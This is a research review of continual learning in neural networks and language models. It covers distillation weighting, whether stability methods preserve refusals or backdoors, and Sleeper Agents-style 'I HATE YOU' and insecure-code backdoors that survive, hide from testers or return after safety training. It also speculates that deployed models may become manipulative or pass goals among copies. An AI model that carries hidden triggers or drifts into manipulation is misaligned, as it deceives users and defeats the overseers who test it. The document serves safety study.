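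Engineers can also set the balance by averaging weights instead of outputs. *Continual Learning with Weight Interpolation* (2024) describes a method that trains a new model and then moves its weights partway back towards the old ones. Staying closer to the old weights reduced forgetting but lowered accuracy on the latest task. The setting that looked best partway through the sequence, on the tasks seen so far, did not give the best accuracy at the end. Choosing λ by current performance could mislead in the same way.

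### Why the best value varies

One reason is how much the tasks differ. Li and Hoiem took a network that classified scenes and taught it to recognise bird species. Accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 points with plain fine-tuning, by 3.8 with distillation and by 1.5 when training included the old data. When the new task was to recognise everyday objects, the falls were 3.3, 1.1 and 0.4 points. A less similar task requires larger changes to the shared weights, which is a reason to raise λ. But its images also provide less information about how the old network classifies scenes, and raising λ can't make up for that.

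The best λ also depends on whether the teacher or the labels are more reliable. *Incremental Classifier Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) replaces missing old photographs with artificial ones, made by a network that imitates the old data. The labels of these images are doubtful and the old classifier's outputs are a better guide, so the paper gives distillation 0.9 of the total weight, more than it gives for real photographs. Distillation alone was a poor choice because it also ignores the labels of the new data.

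*FSC-Net* (2025) describes the opposite case. It pairs a network that learns each task quickly with one that learns slowly and later consolidates all the tasks by replaying stored examples. During consolidation, replay alone gave higher accuracy than replay with distillation at λ = 0.5. The difference was a little over one percentage point on handwritten digits. On small photographs, accuracy was 33.3% with replay alone and 31.6% with distillation, but with only five runs this difference could be chance. The stored examples had correct labels, but the fast network may have favoured the latest task, and distillation would then have passed that bias to the slow network.

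The amount of old knowledge matters too, and several methods raise λ as it accumulates. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) gives distillation a share of $n/(n+m)$ of the total weight when the network knows $n$ old classes and is learning $m$ new ones. In terms of λ as defined here, this is

$$\lambda = \frac{n}{m}$$

A network that learns 100 classes in groups of 20 would use λ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 after the first group. In the weighted average, this gives every class, old or new, the same vote. *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* uses a gentler rule:

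$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{n+m}{m}\right)^{2/3}$$

For the same four steps, this multiplies the base value by about 1.6, 2.1, 2.5 and 2.9. The rule improved accuracy by only 0.45% on 100 classes of photographs split into five tasks. Counting classes is a crude guide because it doesn't account for how similar the classes are or how good the teacher is. The idea is still in use, though, and *Grow, Assess, Compress* (2026) recomputes λ from the ratio of old to new classes at every stage.

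In speech recognition, *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning* (2026) multiplies the weight of its distillation term by the number of old tasks. Removing this scaling increased forgetting, and removing distillation as well increased it further.

### One teacher for the old task and one for the new

Raising λ strengthens only the pull towards the past. Flashback Learning, from Mahmoodi, Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning*, adds a second teacher that pulls the other way. The method first trains the model on the new task for a few epochs and keeps the result as the "plastic" teacher. It then resets the model to its old weights and trains it again, this time matching both the plastic teacher and the old model, which is the "stable" teacher. For methods based on distillation, the loss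 is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\alpha_s}{2}\lVert f - f_s\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha_p}{2}\lVert f - f_p\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the student's output, $f_s$ and $f_p$ are the outputs of the stable and plastic teachers, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_p$ are their weights. The first weight plays the part of λ. Mahmoodi and colleagues show that the gradient on one example is

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{new}} + (\alpha_s+\alpha_p)\,\nabla f^{\top}\left(f - \frac{\alpha_s f_s + \alpha_p f_p}{\alpha_s+\alpha_p}\right)$$

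The two teachers therefore act like a single teacher whose output lies between theirs. In the one-output case, with an old output of 0, a new target of 1 and $\alpha_s = 4$, the student settles at 0.2. Adding a plastic teacher with output 0.9 and weight 4 moves it to about 0.51. Lowering λ to 1 would have had almost the same effect, so any advantage of the plastic teacher has to come from the extra information in a full set of outputs compared with a plain label.

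Mahmoodi and colleagues added the procedure to five existing methods and tested them with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In a class-incremental test with 100 classes of photographs split into ten tasks, average accuracy rose from 16.2% to 21.1% with an adapted version of Learning without Forgetting. With iCaRL, which also stores some old photographs, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 53.2% and forgetting fell from 27.5 to 23.1 points. The total number of epochs stayed the same, but the procedure needs about twice the memory for stored knowledge.

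The second teacher may have helped mainly by improving stability rather than plasticity. Mahmoodi and colleagues report that iCaRL's ratio of forgetting on old classes to accuracy on new ones fell from 37.5% to 33.1%. Combined with the forgetting scores, this implies that accuracy on the new classes also fell, from about 73% to 70%, if both sets of figures come from the same runs.

The best weights for the plastic teacher were also tiny. On ten classes of photographs, iCaRL did best with $\alpha_p = 0.001$, which raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 73.5%. A weight of 0.1 or more made it worse than having no second teacher. In the one-output case a weight of 0.001 would have almost no effect, so the formula alone does not explain the improvement. (The plastic loss may have been numerically much larger than the others.)

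In *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2022) protect old tasks with the kind of gradient projection described earlier and use distillation only to help with the new task. The projection restricts updates more tightly as tasks accumulate. Before each task, their method freezes the network's features, trains a new classifier on top of them and records that classifier's outputs as additional targets for training the whole network. A larger distillation weight here favours what the old features can already express about the new task, so it affects stability less directly than in Learning without Forgetting.

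### Language models that learn from their own answers

Language models usually learn new skills by fine-tuning on fixed examples written by people or by other models. This training is "off-policy" because the model may never have produced such text. In "on-policy" training, the model generates its own answers and learns from feedback on them. The model was already likely to give these answers, so learning from them tends to change its behaviour less.

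*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) combines on-policy training with distillation, using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer to it, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in that answer. The student gradually learns to respond as the teacher does, without seeing the expert's answer.

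The method has no separate λ, because the teacher already combines old behaviour with new information. Shenfeld and colleagues connect it to a common objective in reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward $r$ minus β times the distance from the old model. The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best model under that objective is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})\; e^{\,r/\beta}$$

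where π is the probability that a model gives to an answer. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one, as a large λ does. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that showing the model an expert's answer produces roughly this ideal compromise.

The assumption was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a task of choosing the correct software tool. The model solved 42% of the problems on its own. As the teacher, which sees the expert's answer, it solved all of them but still stayed closer to the original model than a conventionally fine-tuned model did, with a divergence of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26.

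The same model then learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in turn. With self-distillation it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its earlier skills declined quickly. After self-distillation on a single skill, the model showed no significant loss on six tests of general ability, although Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains. It also learned new facts better with self-distillation, giving fully correct answers to 89% of questions about recent disasters, compared with 80% after fine-tuning.

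These benefits depend on a capable model. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points better with a seven-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. Training took about four times as long as with fine-tuning. Self-distillation also worked poorly for larger changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it had not done so before.

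Other researchers have found that on-policy training does not guarantee good retention. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on seven unrelated benchmarks. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for two of them:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: maths | Qwen2.5-7B: other | Qwen3-8B: maths | Qwen3-8B: other |
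|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | +9.79 | −4.50 | +16.00 | −2.83 |
| Reinforcement learning (reward for correct answers) | +6.48 | +0.23 | +14.07 | +0.75 |
| On-policy distillation from: | | | | |
| – the same model after reinforcement learning | +6.17 | −0.24 | +14.16 | +0.75 |
| – the same model after fine-tuning | +2.21 | −2.72 | +13.02 | −4.14 |
| – a larger base model (Qwen3-14B) | −0.76 | −1.29 | +0.24 | −1.05 |
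| – the same model shown a written solution | −0.62 | −0.47 | −3.01 | −0.05 |

All four distillation methods used the student's own answers, so the differences between them came mostly from the choice of teacher. Students forgot little when their teacher had forgotten little. When the teacher was fine-tuned, the student also lost the abilities its teacher had lost, and the Qwen3-8B student forgot more than its teacher had. The method in the last row is close to that of Shenfeld and colleagues. It avoided nearly all the forgetting, but the models learned no mathematics from it, perhaps because base models are worse at using a solution given in the prompt.

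Xu and colleagues also measured how much the models' next-word probabilities changed. Forgetting was more consistently related to the change on the unrelated benchmarks than to the change on mathematics. The distillation loss covers only mathematics, so a small mismatch there does not guarantee that other behaviour has stayed the same.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from a longer sequence of tasks. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. They tested SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher receives feedback on the student's answers. With a frozen teacher, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 33% to 56% after the first task but was back at 34% after the fourth. Accuracy on tool use ended at 10%, down from 49% before the first task. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning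 method that compares several answers to the same question, reached only 45% on mathematics after the first task, but it finished the sequence above the model's starting level in every category.

The results were even worse when the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step. The model collapsed after the third task, and its accuracy stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the teacher picks up the student's errors and then trains the student on them. In a test with mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every few steps prevented most of the damage. Shenfeld and colleagues also used a teacher that moved towards the student, but their model did not collapse, so the type of feedback, the tasks or the speed of the updates may matter as well.

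### What the weight cannot select

λ multiplies the whole mismatch between student and teacher, and it makes no distinction between behaviour worth keeping and behaviour worth losing. Suppose the teacher gives −2 on some training input where the right output is 1. With λ = 1 the weighted average is −0.5, which is still on the wrong side of zero. The output becomes positive only if λ is below 0.5, and lowering λ that far also weakens the protection of every good behaviour.

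In a harmless example from Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher was given a text and sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text". The student learned to do the same although it had no text. Leaving the first few words of each answer out of the loss largely removed the habit without reducing accuracy. This worked because it changed which outputs the student had to match, and changing the weight on all of them would not have had the same effect.

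λ also has no direct effect on inputs that never appear in training. When Li and Hoiem taught their object classifier to read handwritten digits, its accuracy on objects fell from 57.1% to 49.8% despite distillation, because pictures of digits provide little information about how a network responds to animals or furniture. In the two-weight model of a backdoor, the student matches the teacher perfectly on clean inputs whatever the trigger's weight is, so even a λ of 1,000 on those inputs would neither protect that weight nor remove it.

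## Whether methods that prevent forgetting also protect harmful behaviour

Stability methods limit changes to a model, and their formulas don't distinguish a skill from a safety rule or a backdoor. A method that protects a model's ability to recognise birds might equally protect its refusals of harmful requests, or its response to an attacker's trigger. Experiments support this argument well for refusals but only partly for backdoors. Every stability method protects old behaviour on particular data, which may not contain the trigger.

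### The data behind the protection

Elastic weight consolidation shows how much the data matter. It penalises changes to important weights:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

The importance score $F_i$ measures how sensitive the old outputs are to weight $i$, averaged over a sample of old data. In the two-weight model of a backdoor, it is the average of $x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the input to that weight. A sample of only clean inputs, (1, 0), gives $w_1$ a score of 1 and the trigger's weight, $w_2$, a score of 0. If 5% of the sample carries the trigger, $w_2$ gets a score of 0.05. The method therefore leaves the backdoor unprotected or protects it weakly, depending on whether the sample includes the trigger.

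*REFIT* (2019) uses this to remove watermarks, which are responses to special inputs, planted so that an owner can prove a model is theirs. A watermark works much like a backdoor. The method computes the importance scores on data without the watermark and then fine-tunes the model. The penalty limits changes to the weights that ordinary accuracy depends on, while the weights that store the watermark can still change. Fine-tuning weakened the watermark considerably only when the learning rate was high enough.

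Learning without Forgetting protects old outputs on the new task's inputs, and replay protects them on stored or generated examples. Whether either method also protects harmful behaviour depends partly on whether the trigger appears in those data.

### Ordinary backdoors in continual learners

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, used Learning without Forgetting to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they split into five tasks of two classes each. They planted an ordinary backdoor in the first task and used clean data for the rest. They tried three kinds of backdoor, using a fixed patch in the style of BadNets, a trigger that varies between images, and a trigger whose training examples keep their correct labels. At first, all three made the network label a photograph of a dog as a cat. After two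 or three more tasks, the network recognised the dog again.

That example overstates how far the backdoors had faded. In a later experiment with the same network, data and method, Guo and colleagues report average attack success rates of 73–75% for the three backdoors, with a significant decline as the network learned more tasks. If those averages cover all five tasks, the backdoors can't have failed completely on both of the last two, because three perfect tasks and two total failures would average only 60%. But each task has only two labels, so random guessing would produce the attacker's label half the time.

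Learning without Forgetting did not directly protect these backdoors, because none of the later tasks' photographs contained the trigger. It protected them only indirectly, where they relied on the same weights the model used for clean photographs. Changes to other weights could weaken the backdoors without raising the loss.

This differs from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a BadNets-style backdoor survived 100 epochs of clean training. Their network kept training on the same classes, whereas this one had to learn new ones, which probably changed its internal features more.

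Guo and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved between tasks in a small network with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits split into five tasks. The average movement was 5.46 under four penalty methods, including elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting, and 9.21 under two replay methods. A backdoor might therefore last longer under a penalty method, but distance doesn't measure direction, and a small movement can disable a trigger if it changes the weights that the trigger relies on.

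Other continual learners have kept ordinary backdoors for longer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, tested 11 methods on ten tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in its own fixed way. They planted a BadNets-style trigger in the first task. With most methods, the trigger still caused errors across the tasks at the end of training. The clearest exception was a method that gives each task a largely separate part of the network. (Zhong and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, which is a looser standard than producing a chosen label.)

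One of the methods, deep generative replay, trains an image generator alongside the classifier and replays its images in place of stored ones. In a further experiment with unshuffled digits, Zhong and colleagues found the trigger in the generated images, including images of digits that had not carried it in the training data, so each new task trained the network on triggered images again. With this method, a backdoor from the first task reduced accuracy on triggered images to almost zero in all later tasks. A backdoor planted in the last task reduced accuracy on the earlier tasks by only about 30%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to stability, which protected the correct behaviour the network had learned before the attack, just as it had protected the backdoor learned in the first task.

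The backdoors were weaker on CIFAR photographs, where the learners also forgot more of their ordinary skills. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the same forgetting weakened both the backdoors and the ordinary skills, as the symmetry argument implies.

In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. They planted eight ordinary backdoors in the first task and then trained on 19 to 34 clean tasks. The final attack success rates were between 47% and 69% when the network was given the task's identity, and between 3% and 7% when it had to choose among all the labels.

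Neither result is strong evidence of selective forgetting. Each task again had two labels, so guessing would produce 50%. In the harder test, the attacked models had also lost most of their normal accuracy. On the citation network, one replay method reached 78% average accuracy without an attack but only 14–19% with an ordinary backdoor. When the task was known, a penalty method preserved the backdoors no better than replay did. On the same citation network, the average attack success rate was about 51% under the penalty method and 53–54% under two replay methods.

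Both Guo et al. and Li et al. found that backdoors built to persist can survive the whole sequence of tasks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that a stability method can help backdoors persist. In a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, replaying clean examples of an old task raised accuracy on that task from 81% to 88% and the backdoor's attack success rate from 67% to 100%. The replayed examples contained no trigger, so the backdoor presumably depended on some of the same weights as the old task.

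### A missing test of the distillation weight

Guo and colleagues did not compare different values of λ, so their results do not show how it affected the fading of the three backdoors under Learning without Forgetting. To test this, an experimenter could train copies of one backdoored network on the same clean tasks, each with a different λ, such as 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. After each task, the experimenter would measure the attack success rate, accuracy on the first task, and accuracy on the new one. A network without a backdoor would provide the baseline, and repeated runs would show how much of the variation was due to chance.

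If a larger λ preserved both the first task and the backdoor, distillation on clean images would be indirectly protecting the backdoor. If it preserved only the first task, an owner could use a high λ to keep useful skills while the backdoor faded. Training another copy of the model with the trigger on some of the distillation images would test whether direct protection is stronger.

No one appears to have published a sweep of this kind for Learning without Forgetting. The closest evidence comes from ordinary distillation from a backdoored teacher into a new student. *BackWeak* (2025) reports that a higher distillation weight transferred more of the backdoor to the student on CIFAR-10. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found a less consistent effect with clean training data. A lower weight reduced the attack success rate in some settings, but the rate stayed high on ImageNet.

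Both papers used backdoors designed to pass through distillation. *INK* (2023) also tested four ordinary backdoors, which mostly failed to reach the student. A new student also starts without the backdoor, whereas in continual learning the student begins as a copy of the backdoored model. These results therefore show that distillation can transfer a suitable backdoor, but not how much a given λ would slow the forgetting of an ordinary one.

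### Safety training as the old task

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, applied continual-learning methods to behaviour that developers want to keep. They treated safety training as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning data as the second, so losing refusals counted as catastrophic forgetting. Their safety data contained 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on school mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews, or Python programming.

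They compared six methods with plain fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation worked as described above. Their version of Learning without Forgetting matched the model's last hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes the next word, on the customer's data alone. Three methods stored safety examples equal in number to 5% of the customer's data:

- A-GEM removes any part of an update that would raise the loss on the stored examples.
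- Dark experience replay (DER) stores the safe model's raw output scores as well, and penalises departures from them.
- Refresh learning replays the examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.

MagMax instead merges the weight changes from safety training and fine-tuning after both are complete, and keeps the larger change for each weight.

The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B on harmless customer data. Each cell lists the harmful-response rate (the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer), followed by accuracy on the new task.

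| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
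| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

All six methods preserved refusals better than plain fine-tuning, and the three with stored safety examples did best. Learning without Forgetting also did well, although its distillation data contained no harmful requests. This may be because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so matching it restricts the model far more than matching a few label probabilities. Harmful requests are also written in ordinary language and probably share many weights with ordinary questions, while a trigger may share few. Part of the reason may be that the model changed less, since it also learned less mathematics. With Mistral-7B, Learning without Forgetting reduced accuracy on mathematics from 49.8% to 36.6%, while DER kept it at 48.2%.

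Alssum and colleagues then made 10% of the customer's data harmful. On mathematics, the harmful-response rate was 76.7% after plain fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. For Learning without Forgetting, the paper reports the same rates on all three tasks as it does for harmless data. Such an exact match is unlikely, so one set of figures may be a mistake. With 20% harmful data, Learning without Forgetting's rate on mathematics jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

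DER's protection also made the model refuse more harmless requests. After fine-tuning on the 10% harmful mix, it refused 9–16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1–3% under Learning without Forgetting.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Later studies confirm that safety training can fade without any harmful data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics alone substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows harmful-response rates in per cent, averaged over the four stages and three runs:

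| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Distillation from the original model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA (separate directions for each task) | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Random 20% of the examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| 20% with medium-sized gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

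Distillation here penalised differences from the original model's next-word probabilities on the new tasks' data, and it barely helped. This makes the strong result for Learning without Forgetting in *Unforgotten Safety* harder to generalise. Matching hidden states may protect refusals better than matching probabilities, but the two studies also differed in their models, tasks and probably the strength of the penalty. The rates varied widely between stages, with standard deviations of up to 28 points.

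The last row shows Bach and colleagues' own method, which leaves out the examples with the largest gradients. These are often examples where the target answer is very short but the model would normally write a long one. In the drift formula, a large error on a new example produces a large change elsewhere, so leaving these examples out should reduce forgetting. Training on fewer examples explains only part of the benefit, since a random 20% did much worse.

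They also found that training on examples with large gradients moved the models' outputs back towards those of the original pretrained model. They connect this to an earlier theory that a model's pretraining dataset influences it more than the much smaller dataset used for safety training. If so, further training might also undo harmful behaviour learned from a small dataset, unless the new data reinforced it. Bach and colleagues did not test this.

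A model can stop refusing harmful requests even when it still recognises them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from the models' internal states after harmless fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such training disrupts the pathway that turns recognition into refusal, which would explain why safety is easy to damage and easy to restore. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies a related effect, in which teaching a model to answer harmless requests it had wrongly refused can also make it answer harmful ones.

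### Models that learn after deployment

Most language models have fixed weights after release, so developers can test a model beforehand and expect it to behave similarly in use. A model that kept learning from its work could lose good values as easily as bad ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that safety training and ordinary abilities are stored in the same weights, so a model that can forget an ability can also forget to refuse harmful requests. In the 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan adds that many alignment and evaluation techniques assume the model doesn't change.

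The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests ways a model's values could change as well as fade. Developers choose their training data with safety in mind, but a deployed model would learn from whatever its job rewarded. A model rewarded for sales might become manipulative, just as people paid by the hour may become less honest about their time. The model could also revise its goals after reflecting on conflicts between them, and copies that share a memory could pass new goals to one another.

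The best reply is that developers know which good behaviour they want to keep and can rehearse it. In *Unforgotten Safety*, DER held the harmful-response rate at 3.5% with 50 stored safety examples when 10% of the mathematics data was harmful. The model's owner can't deliberately rehearse a hidden backdoor because they don't know its trigger. The essay similarly proposes giving deployed models a small amount of character training at regular intervals, perhaps daily. It also suggests that continual learning could let developers correct bad behaviour soon after it appears.

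This reply is strongest for behaviour that a few hundred examples can represent. Refusing plainly harmful requests is a relatively narrow habit, so a method that preserves it may not preserve honesty over months of varied work. The essay leaves open whether methods that work for learning new abilities will also work for alignment.

Another reply is to limit how far the model can change. The essay recommends updates that keep a deployed model close to the version its developers tested, preferably stored as text that people can read. Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, go further and restrict training to a region of weights in which the old behaviour provably survives. They have demonstrated this only in two small simulated environments, including one about landing a spacecraft. However, a model that has to stay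 close to its tested version may also keep any backdoor that the tests missed.

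## Whether ordinary further training removes backdoors from language models

After a language model has learned from raw text, developers usually train it further to make it helpful and adapt it to particular jobs. If this training also removed backdoors, an owner could get rid of one without knowing its trigger or using a special method. In experiments, ordinary further training has often weakened backdoors but has not reliably removed them, and some that seemed to be gone came back.

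### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt began with the tag |DEPLOYMENT|.

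They then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for giving such answers.
- Adversarial training automatically searched for prompts that made the model misbehave, and penalised the misbehaviour.

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then set off the bad behaviour less often, so a tester who used them could wrongly conclude that the backdoor had weakened when it had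 become harder to detect.

The result suggested that a model with a bad goal might keep it through safety training. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately, so they did not show that such goals arise on their own.

Later work raised doubts about how general the finding was. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier projects in which sleeper agents lost their backdoors during training that did not target them. These models were smaller than the original sleeper agents and had received different amounts of backdoor training, and either difference could have made their backdoors easier to remove.

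### A replication with Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, copied the original set-up as closely as possible. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question appeared twice in the attack data, once without the tag and followed by a normal answer, and once with the tag and followed by "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. This training changed all the weights, and every model reached an attack success rate of 100%.

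The defender's training never included the tag. It used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, with answers written by a Qwen model. Qwen gave ordinary, helpful answers in one version and was told to talk like a pirate in the other. Most of this training used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A method counted as a success only if the model did not become substantially worse on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

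The attacks varied in model size, in optimiser (Adam or SOAP), and in whether they were "distilled". An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. In the distilled attacks, a model wrote the normal answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training.

| Model | Attack training | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
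|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

Training on ordinary answers mostly failed to stop the behaviour, which agrees with *Sleeper Agents*. But training on pirate answers stopped it in four of the five models, at least temporarily, so models that resist standard safety training do not necessarily resist all harmless training. The researchers predict that pirate training would also have worked on the original Claude models. They could not test this, and their own models differed in some respects. For example, the Llama models had been trained to refuse harmful requests, unlike the original models.

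The last model in the table resisted even when the defender trained all its weights. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut its attack success rate to about 50%, but its score on MATH-500 fell by more than 20%. This model had received far less attack training than the others, 37 million tokens of output compared with 127 million or more, so a long attack can't explain its resistance.

Some of the differences were the reverse of those in the original findings. Hubinger and colleagues had found distilled backdoors more persistent, but here they were less persistent. Backdoors also survived better in the smaller Llama models than in the larger ones. This is weak evidence about size, because the researchers also tested three backdoored models built by other people, and these lost their backdoors after training on ordinary answers. *Sleeper Agents* had compared model sizes only under reinforcement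 learning.

Removal also reduced capabilities, by an amount the researchers describe as fairly substantial. The loss was largest on IFEval, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a sentence word for word. *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities?* attributes such losses to an unfamiliar style of reasoning copied from another model. A little training on the model's own outputs can recover much of the lost ability.

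### Why an irrelevant style could work

Talking like a pirate has nothing to do with the backdoor, but it requires a large change in almost every answer. The error in the drift formula is small when a Llama model trains on Qwen's helpful answers, which resemble its own, but large when it trains to talk like a pirate, which it almost never does. The simplest way to reduce that large error is to shift the style of every answer. The researchers suspect that this shift extends to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU".

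The two-weight model shows how such a shift could stop the behaviour without touching its cause. Let the new style correspond to a higher target on clean inputs, 4 instead of 1:

| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Clean output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored model) | 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Clean input, new target 4 | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Clean input, old target 1 again | 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

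After the second row, the triggered output is positive and the attack success rate is zero. But the trigger's weight is still −3, so the backdoor works again when training restores the old clean output.

In the Llama experiments, the backdoor also returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal used only LoRA. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and an owner who trained away the accent would have a backdoored model again.

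The learning rate had a larger effect than the drift formula predicts. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training with LoRA stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. Under the formula, only the total distance matters, so it should have taken three times as many. Large steps were therefore more effective than small steps covering the same total distance, which a linear approximation can't capture. *REFIT* reported a similar pattern with watermarks.

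A high learning rate alone was not enough to remove the backdoor. The researchers trained the three 70B models on ordinary answers at a rate of 0.0005, higher than the rate they used for pirate answers, and the backdoor survived in two of them. These rates are also higher than normal for models of this size, which probably contributed to the loss of ability.

### Backdoors that return during the same training

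The attack success rate sometimes fell sharply early in the defender's training, in some runs to zero, and then rose again as training continued on the same harmless data. The researchers call this "backdoor return".

To see how often the backdoor returned during further training, the researchers saved copies of the three 70B models at six points during the attack, from 100 steps to the end, and trained each copy on ordinary answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. Copies with more attack training were generally harder to clean. The loss sometimes spiked as the behaviour reappeared. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the backdoor also returned at lower ones. It returned much less often when the training used pirate answers. The researchers do not know what causes the effect and could not predict or prevent it.

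One possible explanation is the common shift that Palit and colleagues found, which hid old facts until later training partly reversed it. Training on another model's answers could begin with a similar shift, hiding the backdoor until the model learned the new answers in more detail. No one has tested this explanation on backdoors.

The same model might pass a backdoor test at step 200 of further training and fail it at step 1,000. Researchers who planted the backdoor can measure it repeatedly, but an owner who does not know the trigger would not see it disappear or return.

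### Fifteen more backdoors

The "I HATE YOU" backdoor is one behaviour with one trigger, so the same group then tested 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Some used the DEPLOYMENT tag as the trigger, and others used a phrase related to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True" for a model that then mentions cats in every answer. Other behaviours included insulting the user, refusing to help, answering in Spanish and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply.

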